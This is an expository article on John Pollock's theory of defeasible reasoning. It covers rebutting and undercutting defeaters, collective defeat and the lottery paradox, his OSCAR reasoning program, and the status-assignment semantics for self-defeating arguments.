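# John L. Pollock's theory of defeasible reasoning: rebutting and undercutting defeaters

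## Prima facie reasons and the two kinds of defeater, 1957 to 1986

John L. Pollock (1940–2009) was an American philosopher at the University of Arizona who worked mainly on epistemology, the theory of knowledge and justified belief. He is best known for his theory of defeasible reasoning, reasoning whose conclusion a person may have to withdraw after learning more, even though all the premises still hold. He held that most good reasoning is of this kind.

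The theory began with a problem about perception. When a wall looks grey, it seems reasonable to believe that it is grey, but its look does not entail its colour. As Pollock points out in *Defeasible Reasoning*, a late survey of his views, a white wall in dim light can also look grey. One way to connect the two was to build physical objects logically out of facts about sensation, so that enough facts about how things look would settle how they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Defeasible Reasoning*, philosophers had abandoned that project by the middle of the twentieth century and turned with new attention to how the senses bear on the external world at all.

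In an autobiographical essay in *Epistemology*, Pollock recalls rediscovering Hume's problem of induction as a high school student. He saw that no number of observed cases entails a general law, and for a couple of weeks he was horrified and thought that nobody could know anything. He then decided that the mistake was to demand entailment, and that good reasons need not be deductive.

### From contract law to epistemology

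The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart took the word "defeasible" from property law and applied it to contracts, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*. An offer, an acceptance and consideration (something of value given in exchange) normally make a contract, but fraud or incapacity can void it even when all three are present. Hart presented the idea to the Aristotelian Society, a British philosophical society, in 1949 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, or in 1948 according to Pollock.

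In 1957, according to Pollock, Roderick Chisholm became the first epistemologist to use the term, which he took from Hart. Chisholm argued that someone who has the experience of seeing something red may presume that something red is there. The presumption lapses if the person learns that the surroundings are abnormal in a relevant way, for instance that all the light is red. In 1966 Chisholm described defeat more generally: evidence *e* may make a hypothesis *h* evident, while *e* together with some further evident proposition *d* does not. This identifies when defeat has happened but doesn't explain how *d* causes it, which Pollock's distinction addresses.

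Pollock first wrote about defeasible reasoning in an appendix to his 1965 doctoral dissertation, and published his first paper on it in 1967. He followed this with an essay in 1970, a further paper on perception in 1971 and the book *Knowledge and Justification* in 1974. His theory closely resembles Chisholm's idea, and he is usually said to have developed it from there. Pollock writes, however, that to the extent other philosophers influenced his early views, the main influence was probably Wittgenstein's remarks about criteria in the *Philosophical Investigations*. He also thought that most philosophers of the time used defeasibility as a tool for other problems and gave little thought to its logic. He studied it further because he could not see how to use the tool properly without understanding its logic.

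### Arguments, reasons and a test

For Pollock, a reasoner builds an argument out of reasons, each of which licenses one step from premises to a conclusion. The conclusion of one step can serve as a premise of the next. Philosophers usually write arguments as lists, but Pollock regards much of the order in such a list as arbitrary. If someone establishes P by one line of thought and "if P then Q" by another, and then infers Q, it doesn't matter which line of thought is written first.

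Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, writes a reason as a pair ⟨Γ, p⟩: first the set Γ of its premises, then its conclusion p. There are two sorts:

- A **conclusive reason** is one whose premises logically entail its conclusion.
- A **prima facie reason** is one whose premises do not entail the conclusion but create a presumption in its favour, which further information can defeat.

An object's looking red is a prima facie reason to believe that it is red, and a run of observed cases is a prima facie reason to believe a generalization. A high probability is also a prima facie reason, in the pattern that Pollock calls the statistical syllogism: this is an A, and an A is very likely to be a B, so this is a B. For example, he is right to expect his keys to fall when he drops them, although dropped things do not always fall, since a tornado might carry them off.

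Pollock distinguishes defeasible steps from deductive ones by asking what the reasoner would have to give up along with the conclusion. If someone deduces that whales are warm-blooded from the premises that all mammals are warm-blooded and whales are mammals, they cannot deny the conclusion without also denying a premise. By contrast, someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, makes a defeasible step in concluding that all swans are white. If they then see a black swan in Australia, they must give up the generalization but have no reason to take back any of their earlier observations. An inference may be defeasible even if nobody ever has occasion to withdraw it, because the test concerns what new information *could* force.

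The test also separates defeat from other ways of losing a justification. If one of the white "swans" had turned out to be a goose, the argument would have lost a premise, which is not defeat. McGrath, in *Undercutting Defeat*, contrasts forgetting with defeat, in which the ground of the earlier justification remains but no longer justifies the belief.

### Reasons that induction cannot supply

Pollock held that "x looks red to me" is a prima facie reason for "x is red", even though looking red does not entail being red. He also held that this reason does not derive from anything more basic, least of all from a definition of "red", and he doubted that such definitions exist. This position was radical at the time. He thought we explain a concept like "red" by explaining how to reason with it, and that the prima facie reason is part of that explanation.

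He went on to argue that the perceiver need not have any belief about how things look. For example, a man glances at his dinner table and judges that the cat is on it, licking the plates. He doesn't think that a fuzzy brown shape appears to be above an oval surface. The experience itself justifies his belief about the cat. Pollock called this view direct realism and defended it in 1971, in *Knowledge and Justification*, and in *Contemporary Theories of Knowledge* (1986). It rejects the assumption, common to most earlier theories, that only beliefs can affect whether a belief is justified.

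People could not learn from experience that things which look red usually are red unless they already trusted perception, which is a reason to treat the connection as basic rather than as an ordinary inductive generalization. To confirm the generalization, one would have to check a good number of red-looking things and find that they were in fact red, and people find out the colours of things by perception. Instruments and other people's reports do not help, because one has to see the dial or hear the report. Induction can teach a person when perception misleads, under coloured lamps for example, but only if the person already trusts perception enough to have data.

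Pollock gives a more detailed argument with the same structure for the assumption that things stay as they were. He credits the argument to the sixth chapter of the 1974 book. Suppose two people stand in a courtyard between two clock towers, and one asks whether the clocks agree. The other reads 2:45 on one clock, turns round, reads 2:45 on the second, and answers that they do. Nobody can look at both clocks at once, so the answer assumes that the first clock did not jump to a quite different time while its reader was turning. Perception in general samples the world at different places and moments. To combine these samples into one picture, people have to assume that what was so a moment ago is still so, unless something indicates otherwise. Pollock calls this principle temporal projection.

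Pollock argues that induction cannot establish that objects' properties tend to last. The induction would require observing objects that have a property and finding that they still have it later, which means recognizing them as the same objects. People recognize objects partly by their properties, such as shape, colour and location. If Pollock's chair and desk exchanged all of these while he was out of the room, he would mistake each for the other when he came back. Recognizing an object therefore presupposes that most of its more salient properties have lasted, which is what the induction was supposed to show. To avoid this circularity, one would have to reidentify objects without regard to their properties, which he takes to be impossible. He concludes that a defeasible presumption of stability must be a primitive part of reasoning about the world.

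Continuous observation seems to settle which object is which, so an opponent might argue that objects one never stops watching could perhaps provide a little evidence about stability. But that evidence would cover only watched objects, and people mostly need the presumption for things they have looked away from. Pollock claims only that induction cannot be the source of the presumption. He allows that induction refines it by teaching people which properties last.

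### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

A prima facie reason supports its conclusion unless something defeats it, and Pollock distinguished two ways this can happen. Let P be a prima facie reason for Q.

- R is a **rebutting defeater** if R is a reason for denying Q.
- R is an **undercutting defeater** if R is a reason for denying that P would not be true unless Q were true.

The first definition applies when, for example, a vase looks red but a trustworthy friend who owns it says that it is white. The friend's word is a reason for thinking that the vase is not red.

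Pollock illustrates the second kind, the undercutting defeater, with red lights. An object looks red to someone who knows that red lights are shining on it and that such lights can make things look red when they are not. It would be unreasonable for this person to infer that the object is red. Yet the lights give no reason to think it is some other colour, because red things also look red under red lights. They give the person reason to doubt that the object's look indicates its colour.

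The clause "P would not be true unless Q were true" expresses that connection. It means that if Q were false, P would be false as well. This holds for a red vase in daylight, where a white vase would not have looked red, but it fails under red lamps, where a white vase would have looked red too. Pollock abbreviates the *denial* of the clause as P ⊗ Q. For the vase, "looks red ⊗ is red" means that it is false that the vase would look red only if it were red. Pollock also says, more loosely, that the truth of the premises does not guarantee the truth of the conclusion under the present circumstances.

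P ⊗ Q can be true whether Q is true or false. If a red vase and a white one are under the red lamps, both look red, and each would have looked red whatever its colour. So P ⊗ Q is true of both vases, while Q is true only of the red one. Somebody who learns only about the lamps should stop believing that a given vase is red, without concluding that it isn't.

Every rebutting defeater also threatens to count as an undercutting one. If a vase looks red but is white, then it is false that it would look red only if it were red. So anyone who keeps the premise P and has a reason to reject Q also has a reason to accept P ⊗ Q. In the late survey, Pollock blocks this by adding that an undercutting defeater attacks the inference in some way other than by giving a reason to think the conclusion false. Later philosophers disputed exactly how it does this.

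The distinction is older than these formulations of it. In a footnote to the 1994 paper, Pollock credits his 1970 essay with first pointing out undercutting defeaters, and *Knowledge and Justification* developed the idea four years later. (The printed footnote has "undercutting" where the sense requires "rebutting".) He adds there that everyone who worked on defeasible reasoning had recognized rebutting defeaters, but some had overlooked that there were any others. He also claimed that the two kinds suffice to describe all defeat. He supported this by reconstructing large blocks of reasoning with only these two kinds, which is good evidence that they cover much of defeat but does not prove that no third kind exists.

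Both kinds appear in Pollock's continuation of the swan example. The black swan in Australia was a rebutting defeater of the strongest sort, because its existence entails that not all swans are white. Suppose that instead of a trip to Australia, we have only the word of Herbert, an ornithologist, that not all swans are white. His statement doesn't entail that he is right, since people do not always speak truly, but it is still a prima facie reason for denying the generalization, which makes it a weaker rebutting defeater.

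Then Simon, whom the reasoner regards as very reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent and not to be believed. Simon casts no doubt on whether Herbert made the statement. Nor does he offer any reason for thinking that all swans are white, since an incompetent man may get something right by accident. His remark supports this proposition:

(Herbert, an ornithologist, denies that all swans are white) ⊗ (not all swans are white)

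The undercutting defeater affects only the inference from Herbert's word to the conclusion. If a second ornithologist had independently said the same as Herbert, Simon's remark would not affect that testimony. A rebutting defeater, by contrast, counts against every defeasible inference to the conclusion it denies. In his diagrams, Pollock therefore draws an arrow from a rebutting defeater to the conclusion and from an undercutting defeater to the inference.

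Rebutting, unlike undercutting, is also symmetrical. The observed white swans support "all swans are white", and Herbert's word supports "not all swans are white". Each conclusion denies the other, so whatever supports one is a reason against the other, and if the two arguments are equally strong, neither has the advantage. (The black swan is different because the step from "this swan is black" to "not all swans are white" is deductive, so no number of white swans can defeat it.) By contrast, Simon gives a reason to distrust the step from Herbert's word to a fact about swans, but Herbert's statement is about swans and gives no reason to think that Simon is unreliable or that Herbert is competent.

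By the end of the example, the reasoner has three arguments. The first supports the generalization, the second defeats the first, and the third defeats the second. Intuitively, the third should reinstate the first, making it reasonable again to believe that all swans are white. The two definitions specify only which arguments attack which, so a further rule is needed to determine which arguments survive.

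## The first formal theory and the OSCAR program, 1987 to 1992

Pollock separates constructing an argument from accepting its conclusion, because the conclusion of one defeasible argument can be a reason to distrust another. If all reasoning were deductive, a person could accept the conclusion of every argument whose premises were in order. A defeasible reasoner keeps all its arguments, including those it currently rejects, because reinstatement may bring a defeated argument back, as in the swan example. It therefore needs a rule for deciding which conclusions to believe.

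Researchers in artificial intelligence had meanwhile run into the same problem. Deductive logic is monotonic, so adding premises never removes a conclusion. In 1980 Raymond Reiter, John McCarthy, and Drew McDermott with Jon Doyle published logics without this property, which became known as nonmonotonic logics. They wanted programs that could plan. A robot planning to cross a room and turn on the light has to assume that the switch will stay where it is, and it must be able to drop that assumption if it learns otherwise.

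These researchers did not know the philosophical work on defeasibility, and Pollock was unaware of their research. He recalls devising a formal semantics in 1979, meaning a precise account of what a reasoner should believe given all its arguments. He did not publish it because he thought nobody would be interested. In *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, Prakken and Horty (2012) judge that in 1979 it would have been the first argument-based theory of defeasible reasoning and one of the first nonmonotonic systems of any kind.

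### The level rule

Pollock set out the theory in a 1987 paper called, like his late survey, "Defeasible Reasoning". The rule sorts arguments into those that are "in" and those that are "out", and repeats the sorting level by level:

- At level 0, every argument is in unless it is self-defeating, meaning that one of its steps defeats another.
- At level *n* + 1, an argument is in if no argument that is in at level *n* defeats it.
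- An argument is **ultimately undefeated** if it is in at every level from some point on.

The levels are stages of a calculation on a fixed set of arguments, not moments in time. In his 1991 paper *Self-Defeating Arguments*, Pollock restates the rule and adds that an argument can be in at a later level only if it was in at level 0. He assumes in this paper that all reasons are equally strong.

Suppose that B defeats A and C defeats B.

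| Level | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | in | in | in |
| 1 | out | out | in |
| 2 | in | out | in |
| 3 and above | in | out | in |

Nothing defeats C, so C is in at every level. C defeats B, so B is out from level 1 on. A is out at level 1 because B was in at level 0, but A is in again from level 2 on. A and C are therefore ultimately undefeated, as reinstatement requires. If A is the argument from the observed white swans, B is Herbert's testimony and C is Simon's remark, then A and B rebut each other, but this changes no entry in the table.

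Longer chains take more levels to settle. If a fourth argument D defeats C, then A is in at level 0, out at level 1, in at level 2, and out from level 3 on. This is why the definition depends on an argument's status from some level on, not at any particular level.

When two equally strong arguments rebut each other, they never settle.

| Level | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | in | in |
| 1 | out | out |
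| 2 | in | in |
| 3 | out | out |

The pattern repeats forever, so neither argument is ultimately undefeated. A simpler rule, that an argument fails exactly when some undefeated argument defeats it, would give no definite answer here, because the status of A and the status of B would each depend on the other. Pollock's rule avoids this circularity by provisionally accepting both arguments and working out what follows.

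Pollock later changed this rule because self-defeating arguments caused more trouble than he had expected. Without such arguments, the original rule matches one of the semantics that Phan Minh Dung later defined for argumentation in general.

### Collective defeat and withholding belief

The deadlock in the second table is the simplest case of collective defeat. Pollock's general principle covers any set of arguments in which every member has at least one defeater and all its defeaters belong to the set. Every member is in at the even levels and out at the odd ones, so none is ultimately undefeated.

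An argument caught in such a deadlock can still keep other arguments from settling. Suppose that Simon calls Herbert incompetent and an equally reliable colleague calls him competent. Simon's argument is in at every even level, so any argument that relies on Herbert's word is out at every odd level. Arguments that rely on Herbert therefore never settle either, although nobody has established that he is incompetent. This seems right, since it would be rash to rely on a witness whose competence is an open question.

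When the reasons for and against a conclusion are tied, a "skeptical" reasoner withholds belief, while a "credulous" one picks a side at random. Some researchers in artificial intelligence thought the choice between them was a matter of taste, but Pollock thought credulous reasoners were "just wrong". He imagines two equally reliable friends. Smith says that it is raining outside, and Jones says that it is a fine sunny day. Someone who admitted having no better reason to believe it was raining than to believe it wasn't, but chose to believe it was raining anyway, would strike everyone as irrational.

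Jon Doyle and Richmond Thomason defended credulous reasoning to Pollock in conversation, arguing that an agent with decisions to make is better off doing something than nothing. Doyle's example was a choice between two equally good picnic sites, where it does seem reasonable to pick one at random. Pollock replied with a medical case in which the evidence is evenly balanced between two diseases. Neither disease is serious if left untreated, but treating the patient for the wrong one would make the illness much worse. A doctor who chose the diagnosis by tossing a coin and treated the patient accordingly could do great harm.

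To illustrate the mistake, suppose the right treatment is worth 1, the wrong treatment −20 and no treatment 0. A doctor who keeps both diagnoses open calculates that treating either disease is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−20) = −9.5, and leaves the patient alone. A doctor who picks a diagnosis by coin toss and believes it no longer accounts for the chance that it is wrong, so he expects treatment to be worth 1 and goes ahead.

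Pollock concludes that the dispute confuses deciding what to believe with deciding what to do. A tie between plans should be broken at random, to avoid the fate of Buridan's ass, which in the medieval tale starved between two equally good bales of hay because it could not choose. A tie in the evidence should be recorded as a tie, so that later practical reasoning can take it into account. A credulous reasoner could avoid the problem in the medical example by remembering that it had chosen its conclusion at random, but it would then be relying on the same record of ignorance that the skeptical reasoner keeps.

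### The lottery

Pollock also uses collective defeat to answer the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg introduced in 1961. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a probability of 0.000001 of being drawn. The statistical syllogism therefore supports the conclusion that ticket 1 will lose, and it equally supports the same conclusion about every other ticket. Together, these conclusions contradict the known fact that one ticket will win.

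A lottery with three tickets shows why this is collective defeat. If tickets 2 and 3 will lose and one ticket must win, then ticket 1 will win. That is a rebutting defeater for the conclusion that ticket 1 will lose. Similarly, ticket 2 will win if tickets 1 and 3 will lose. This argument defeats the argument that ticket 1 will win, which relied on ticket 2 losing. Every argument in the set therefore has a defeater in the set. With a million tickets, the argument that a given ticket will win has among its premises that the other 999,999 will lose.

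Pollock concludes that nobody is warranted in believing that any particular ticket will lose. One may still believe that each ticket is extremely unlikely to win, and these beliefs do not contradict one another.

Kyburg held that it is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, but not to conclude that every ticket will lose. He thought the mistake was to join the separate beliefs together, a habit he called "conjunctivitis". Two propositions can each be very probable while their conjunction is much less so, and in the lottery the conjunction of all million conclusions has probability zero.

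Pollock argues against this by considering whether to buy a ticket. Suppose a ticket costs one dollar, has a one in a million chance of winning, and pays a billion dollars if it wins. Its expected payoff is a thousand dollars, so it would be rational to buy it. But anyone justified in believing that the ticket will definitely lose should refuse it whatever the prize, because they would be wasting a dollar. Pollock infers that the belief isn't justified.

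This reply assumes that a person may treat a justified belief as settled in making decisions. Defenders of Kyburg can deny this and say that a bet should depend on the probabilities, even when the bettor believes one of the outcomes. The reply also counts against beliefs that Pollock wants to keep. He thinks he is justified in expecting his keys to fall when he drops them, but a tiny chance of a tornado could make it worth betting one dollar to win a billion if they don't. The ticket-buying argument alone does not distinguish the keys from the lottery ticket, but collective defeat does, because there is no set of equally good arguments about the keys that contradict one another.

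Pollock also objects to the consequences of giving up conjunction. A pollster asks 100 people which of two products they prefer, notes each answer, and reports that 79 said they preferred product A. The report follows deductively from her notes. If she is 99 per cent sure of each note, and the possible errors are independent, the probability that all the notes are right is only about 0.37. If justification worked like probability, he argues, she could not justifiably report her own result. The problem extends beyond conjunction, since no deductive rule that really needs more than one premise guarantees a conclusion at least as probable as its least probable premise. A follower of Kyburg could answer that some doubt about the exact figure of 79 is appropriate, and that a figure close to it remains very probable. But he would have to calculate a probability before relying on most deductive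 arguments, and people rarely do.

### The statistical syllogism and general reasons

The lottery conclusions depend on the statistical syllogism, the inference from "*c* is a G, and a G is likely to be an F" to "*c* is an F". Pollock allows this inference for any probability above one half, and a higher probability gives a stronger reason for the conclusion.

Its simplest undercutting defeater is the **subproperty defeater**. Suppose that *c* is also an H, and that

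prob(F / G & H) < prob(F / G).

This means that things that are both G and H are less often F than Gs in general. Gs in general are then no longer a good guide to *c*, so the inference from them fails.

Prakken and Horty illustrate this with a bird called Tweety. Nine out of ten observed birds fly, so most birds fly, which is a reason to think that Tweety flies. But Tweety is a penguin, and an ornithologist says that most penguins cannot fly. This allows two new arguments. One applies the statistical syllogism to penguins and concludes that Tweety cannot fly, which rebuts the original conclusion. The other uses the subproperty defeater to undercut the inference from "most birds fly" to "Tweety flies".

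With only the rebutting argument, the reasoner would be deadlocked and have no view about whether Tweety flies. The undercutting argument breaks the deadlock. At level 1 it is the only one of the three arguments that is in. At level 2 the argument that Tweety cannot fly is in again, because the argument that Tweety flies was out at level 1. From then on, the undercutting argument and the argument that Tweety cannot fly stay in, and the argument that Tweety flies stays out. The preference for the narrower class, penguins, thus comes from an undercutting defeater and does not need a separate priority rule.

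The defeater applies even if the probability falls only a little. Suppose 90 per cent of birds in some region migrate, but only 70 per cent of the small ones do. Learning that a bird is small undercuts the inference based on all birds. We still have a reason to think it migrates, but a weaker one, based on the figure for small birds.

Reiter's default logic handles such cases differently. A default is a rule of inference with a consistency condition, such as "if *x* is a bird, and it is consistent to suppose that *x* flies, conclude that *x* flies". Pollock points out a close formal parallel with his own theory. A prima facie reason P for Q with the defeaters R₁, …, Rₙ corresponds to a default that leads from P to Q as long as the denials of R₁, …, Rₙ are consistent with what the reasoner accepts. In a "normal" default, such as the one about birds, the consistency condition applies only to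 the conclusion. Its counterpart would be a prima facie reason with rebutting defeaters but no undercutting ones, and Pollock's experience in epistemology suggested there are no such reasons.

The two approaches differ more in what they treat as a rule. In the usual applications of default logic, "birds fly" is itself a rule of inference, and someone has to write such rules for each subject and provide for their exceptions. For Pollock, "most birds fly" is a premise that the reasoner has learned and can argue for, doubt or withdraw like any other belief. His few, general rules of inference cover perception, memory, induction, the statistical syllogism and the persistence of things over time, and each has its own undercutting defeaters.

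One can write such general rules as defaults in default logic, so the contrast is partly one of practice. It still explains why Pollock called the theories from artificial intelligence "mathematically sophisticated but epistemologically naïve". He had started from the kinds of reasoning people use, and he thought those theories could not accommodate that reasoning.

### Justification, warrant and what a program can do

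The level rule applies to any given set of arguments, but a reasoner never has all the relevant arguments at once. Pollock therefore calls a conclusion **justified** if it is undefeated given the reasoning done so far, and **warranted** if it would be undefeated once the reasoner had constructed every possible argument from its present information.

A conclusion can lose its justification through further reasoning alone, without any new information. Suppose a treasurer announces that the accounts balance and hands out the figures. A member who has read the figures but not added them up is justified in believing the announcement. If she then adds them up and finds a discrepancy, she must withdraw the belief. Pollock later described reasoning as "doubly defeasible", because both new information and further reasoning can overturn a conclusion.

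One might hope to build a program that produces all the warranted conclusions and no others. A program can do this for the theorems of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some" and "not". It searches systematically through the possible proofs and prints each theorem when it finds a proof, so every theorem eventually appears and nothing else does. Logicians call a set that a program can list in this way *recursively enumerable*.

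Reiter and David Israel observed in 1980 that warranted conclusions are not in general recursively enumerable. Pollock explains the difficulty as follows:

1. Suppose the program has a prima facie reason for P. If not-P is a theorem of logic, that defeats P, so P can be warranted only if not-P is *not* a theorem.
2. The program can search for a proof of not-P. If there is one, the search will eventually find it, but if there is none, the search may go on for ever.
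3. No other method can fill the gap. By a theorem of Alonzo Church, no mechanical procedure lists all the non-theorems of first-order logic.

A program that waits for certainty before asserting P will therefore never assert many warranted conclusions, while one that doesn't wait will sometimes assert unwarranted ones. Most designers of defeasible reasoners avoided the problem by using weaker logics, in which a program can always find out whether a formula is a theorem. Pollock thought these logics could express too little for an agent that has to reason about the world.

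His solution, in *How to reason defeasibly* (1992), was to let the program assert conclusions and take them back. He called the standard it must meet **i.d.e.-adequacy**. For every proposition *p* in which the reasoner is interested:

- if *p* is warranted, the reasoner eventually reaches a stage after which *p* is always justified;
- if *p* is unwarranted, the reasoner eventually reaches a stage after which *p* is never justified.

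The program may retract and reinstate *p* any number of times before that final stage. In *OSCAR*, Pollock compares the set of justified conclusions to a vibrating soap bubble that gradually comes to rest. At any moment the bubble covers some points outside its final shape and misses some inside it, but these differences gradually disappear. A purely deductive program, by contrast, never has to retract a conclusion, so its set of conclusions only grows.

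The standard is weaker than it may look, because it doesn't limit how long a proposition takes to settle or provide a signal when it has settled. An agent may therefore act on a conclusion it would have withdrawn after another minute's thought. Pollock accepts this as unavoidable, since people also have to act before they have considered everything. He proved that a reasoner can meet the standard if its prima facie reasons have a suitable structure and the part that constructs arguments is adequate.

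### How OSCAR reasons

Pollock implemented this theory in a program called OSCAR. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The OSCAR Project*, he intended it to become an "artilect", or artificial intellect. OSCAR used his first semantics until 1993.

OSCAR repeatedly draws a conclusion and then recalculates which of its conclusions are defeated. In *The Theoretical Basis*, a chapter of the program's manual, Pollock explains why OSCAR must keep reasoning even from defeated conclusions. Two long arguments may each have a last step that defeats an early step of the other, in which case they should defeat each other collectively. If OSCAR completed one argument and then stopped work on the other because its early step was defeated, it would never reach the second argument's last step and would wrongly accept the first. OSCAR therefore keeps drawing inferences from conclusions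 it has marked as defeated, though it may give those inferences lower priority.

A program that drew every possible inference would drown in useless conclusions. From P alone, logic permits "P or Q", "P or R" and so on without end. OSCAR limits this by working in both directions, forwards from what it has concluded and backwards from the questions it has to answer, which Pollock calls its interests. For example, suppose that its premises are P and "if P then Q", and that the question is whether "Q or R" holds:

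1. Working backwards, OSCAR notes that either Q or R would be enough, and adopts an interest in each.
2. Working forwards from the premises, it infers Q.
3. Q is now both a conclusion and something it was looking for, so OSCAR concludes "Q or R".

OSCAR uses the rule that leads from Q to "Q or R" only backwards, when it is trying to answer a question about such a statement. The questions come from the part of the system that makes plans. An agent with a goal asks which plans would achieve it, and then whether the conditions for carrying out a plan hold. If the agent cannot answer a question by thinking, such as what time it is, it acquires the goal of finding out, for instance by looking at a clock.

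Pollock could not use an existing theorem prover. Many of them assume the negation of the conclusion to be proved and derive a contradiction. When the derivation uses prima facie reasons, a contradiction does not refute the assumption, because the fault may lie in one of the defeasible steps. So he wrote his own deductive reasoner. Pollock reported in *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR* (2000) that it failed to solve 3 of 163 standard problems, while the theorem prover OTTER failed to solve 16. On the problems that both solved, OSCAR was on average 40 times faster. The comparison covered only deduction, so it did not test how well OSCAR determines which defeasible arguments survive.

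## Inference graphs and the problem of self-defeat, 1991 to 2009

The level rule excludes any argument in which one step defeats another. When Pollock first noticed such self-defeating arguments in 1987, he considered them a technical curiosity. By 1991, when he wrote a paper about them, he thought they turned up everywhere and would defeat almost everything else unless a theory handled them well. Three cases persuaded him, and the third led him to give up the level rule.

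### The train, the newspaper and the pink elephant

When the equally reliable Smith and Jones disagree about whether it is raining, the reasoner withholds belief. This should not affect an unrelated conclusion, such as the conclusion, based on the timetable, that the noon train will run. But in classical logic a contradiction entails everything. The reasoner can infer "it is raining or the train will not run" from "it is raining", and then use "it is not raining" to infer "the train will not run". Pollock calls the two claims about the weather R and not-R, and the unrelated conclusion T. The argument for not-T rebuts T, and the same kind of argument can be made against any conclusion.

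Pollock calls arguments whose status never settles under the level rule, such as those for R and not-R, *provisionally defeated*. Unlike an argument that is *defeated outright*, they can still block others. If the argument for not-T were only provisionally defeated, one disagreement about the weather would make the reasoner lose every defeasible belief it has.

Pollock calls another case the "lottery paradox paradox". A newspaper reports that a fair lottery has a million tickets and one winner. For each ticket, the reasoner infers from the report that it will lose. If every ticket loses, there was no such lottery, so these conclusions together entail that the report is false. The reasoning seems to refute the report it rests on, yet people do learn about real lotteries from newspapers.

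Excluding self-defeating arguments solves both problems. The argument against the train contains the steps to R and to not-R, which defeat each other. The argument against the newspaper report uses the report as a premise, so its last step defeats an earlier one.

The same exclusion goes wrong in a case about Robert, who says that the elephant beside him looks pink. People generally tell the truth, so it presumably looks pink, and so it presumably is pink. But the reasoner also has evidence that Robert becomes unreliable in the presence of pink elephants. If the elephant is pink and Robert is unreliable near pink elephants, his word is no longer a good reason to think that the elephant looks pink. The argument therefore undercuts its own early step, the inference that the elephant looks pink. If the level rule excludes the argument, nothing defeats that step. The reasoner may then believe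 each of these claims, that the elephant is pink and that Robert is unreliable near pink elephants, but not their conjunction. Pollock thinks the reasoner should not have accepted that the elephant looks pink.

In 1991 Pollock tried to solve this problem by adding a further kind of defeat, which he called indirect. The evidence about Robert's weakness would then defeat the claim that the elephant looks pink. But this evidence gives no reason to think that the elephant looks some other colour, and by itself it gives no reason to distrust Robert, who may be standing beside a grey elephant. So it is neither a rebutting nor an undercutting defeater, which is hard to reconcile with Pollock's claim that those two kinds suffice. The definition also needed several extra clauses. Pollock dropped the idea in *Justification and Defeat* because such repairs became more ad hoc as the examples became more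 complex.

He found a better idea in two rival theories, though each failed on one of his cases. Default logic handles the train and the newspaper correctly, but it yields no acceptable set of conclusions in a case with the elephant's structure. Circumscription, John McCarthy's method of assuming that as little as possible is abnormal, handles the train and the elephant but cannot establish the newspaper report. In the train case, both theories preserve information about which conclusions can be accepted together. Whenever "it is raining" is acceptable, "it is not raining" is not, so the argument against the train never has both its premises. The level rule loses this information because it gives both claims the same unsettled status.

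### Status assignments

The 1994 theory starts from an inference graph. Each node is a step of inference, and inference links connect it to its *immediate ancestors*, the nodes from which the reasoner directly inferred it. A defeat link runs from a defeating node to the node it defeats. Two arguments for the same conclusion have separate nodes, since they may have different defeaters. A node is *d-initial* if no defeat link ends at it or at any of its ancestors.

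A **partial status assignment** marks some or all of the nodes "undefeated" or "defeated" according to three rules:

1. It marks every d-initial node undefeated.
2. It marks a node undefeated if and only if it marks all the node's immediate ancestors undefeated and all the node's defeaters defeated.
3. It marks a node defeated if and only if it marks at least one immediate ancestor defeated or at least one defeater undefeated.

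A **status assignment** is a partial status assignment that is maximal, meaning that no other one keeps all its marks and adds more. A node is then

- **undefeated** if every status assignment marks it undefeated,
- **defeated outright** if no status assignment marks it undefeated,
- **provisionally defeated** if some status assignments mark it undefeated and others do not.

Roughly, each status assignment is one way of settling all the ties at once, and the reasoner believes only the conclusions that are undefeated in every assignment. Pollock kept this definition in his 1995 book *Cognitive Carpentry*.

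The three-ticket lottery shows how this works once the graph includes the newspaper report, R. As before, the only defeater of "ticket 1 loses" is "ticket 1 wins", which now has R among its premises. The loss of all three tickets also entails not-R, which defeats R. There are exactly three status assignments:

| Node | First | Second | Third | Resulting status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | undefeated | undefeated | undefeated | undefeated |
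| Ticket 1 loses | defeated | undefeated | undefeated | provisionally defeated |
| Ticket 2 loses | undefeated | defeated | undefeated | provisionally defeated |
| Ticket 3 loses | undefeated | undefeated | defeated | provisionally defeated |
| Ticket 1 wins | undefeated | defeated | defeated | provisionally defeated |
| Ticket 2 wins | defeated | undefeated | defeated | provisionally defeated |
| Ticket 3 wins | defeated | defeated | undefeated | provisionally defeated |
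| Not-R | defeated | defeated | defeated | defeated outright |

No assignment can mark all three losses undefeated, because "ticket 1 wins" would then be undefeated too and would defeat "ticket 1 loses". An assignment also cannot mark two losses defeated, because "ticket 1 loses" is defeated only if "ticket 1 wins" is undefeated, and that requires the other two tickets to lose. So not-R always has exactly one defeated ancestor, and the newspaper report remains undefeated.

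In the train case there are two assignments, one that accepts R and one that accepts not-R. The argument against the train needs both R and not-R, so it is defeated in each assignment and cannot defeat the conclusion about the train. More generally, no status assignment can mark a self-defeating node undefeated, because it would also have to mark all the node's ancestors undefeated, including one that defeats another. The level rule had to stipulate this result, but it now follows from the definition.

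Ruling out self-defeating arguments also keeps defeat from spreading too far back along an argument. Suppose someone expects Tweety to fly because most birds do, then learns that Tweety has a broken wing. People in this position stop believing that Tweety flies but still believe that most birds fly. But someone could suppose that most birds fly, infer that Tweety flies, and so conclude that *if* most birds fly, Tweety does. Since Tweety does not fly, it would follow that most birds do not. Such arguments had long puzzled Pollock, but in 1991 he pointed out that they are self-defeating, because the premise that Tweety does not fly defeats the step from "most birds fly" to "Tweety flies".

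The elephant case shows why Pollock allows an assignment to leave some nodes unmarked. If an assignment marks "the elephant looks pink" undefeated, then "the elephant is pink" is undefeated, and so is its combination with the evidence about Robert. But that combination defeats "the elephant looks pink", which must therefore be defeated. If the assignment instead marks "the elephant looks pink" defeated, then the combination is defeated as well. Nothing else defeats Robert's testimony, so "the elephant looks pink" must be undefeated. Neither mark is possible, so the only status assignment leaves all three nodes unmarked. Since no assignment marks them undefeated, they are defeated outright, while the evidence that Robert is unreliable near pink elephants remains undefeated.

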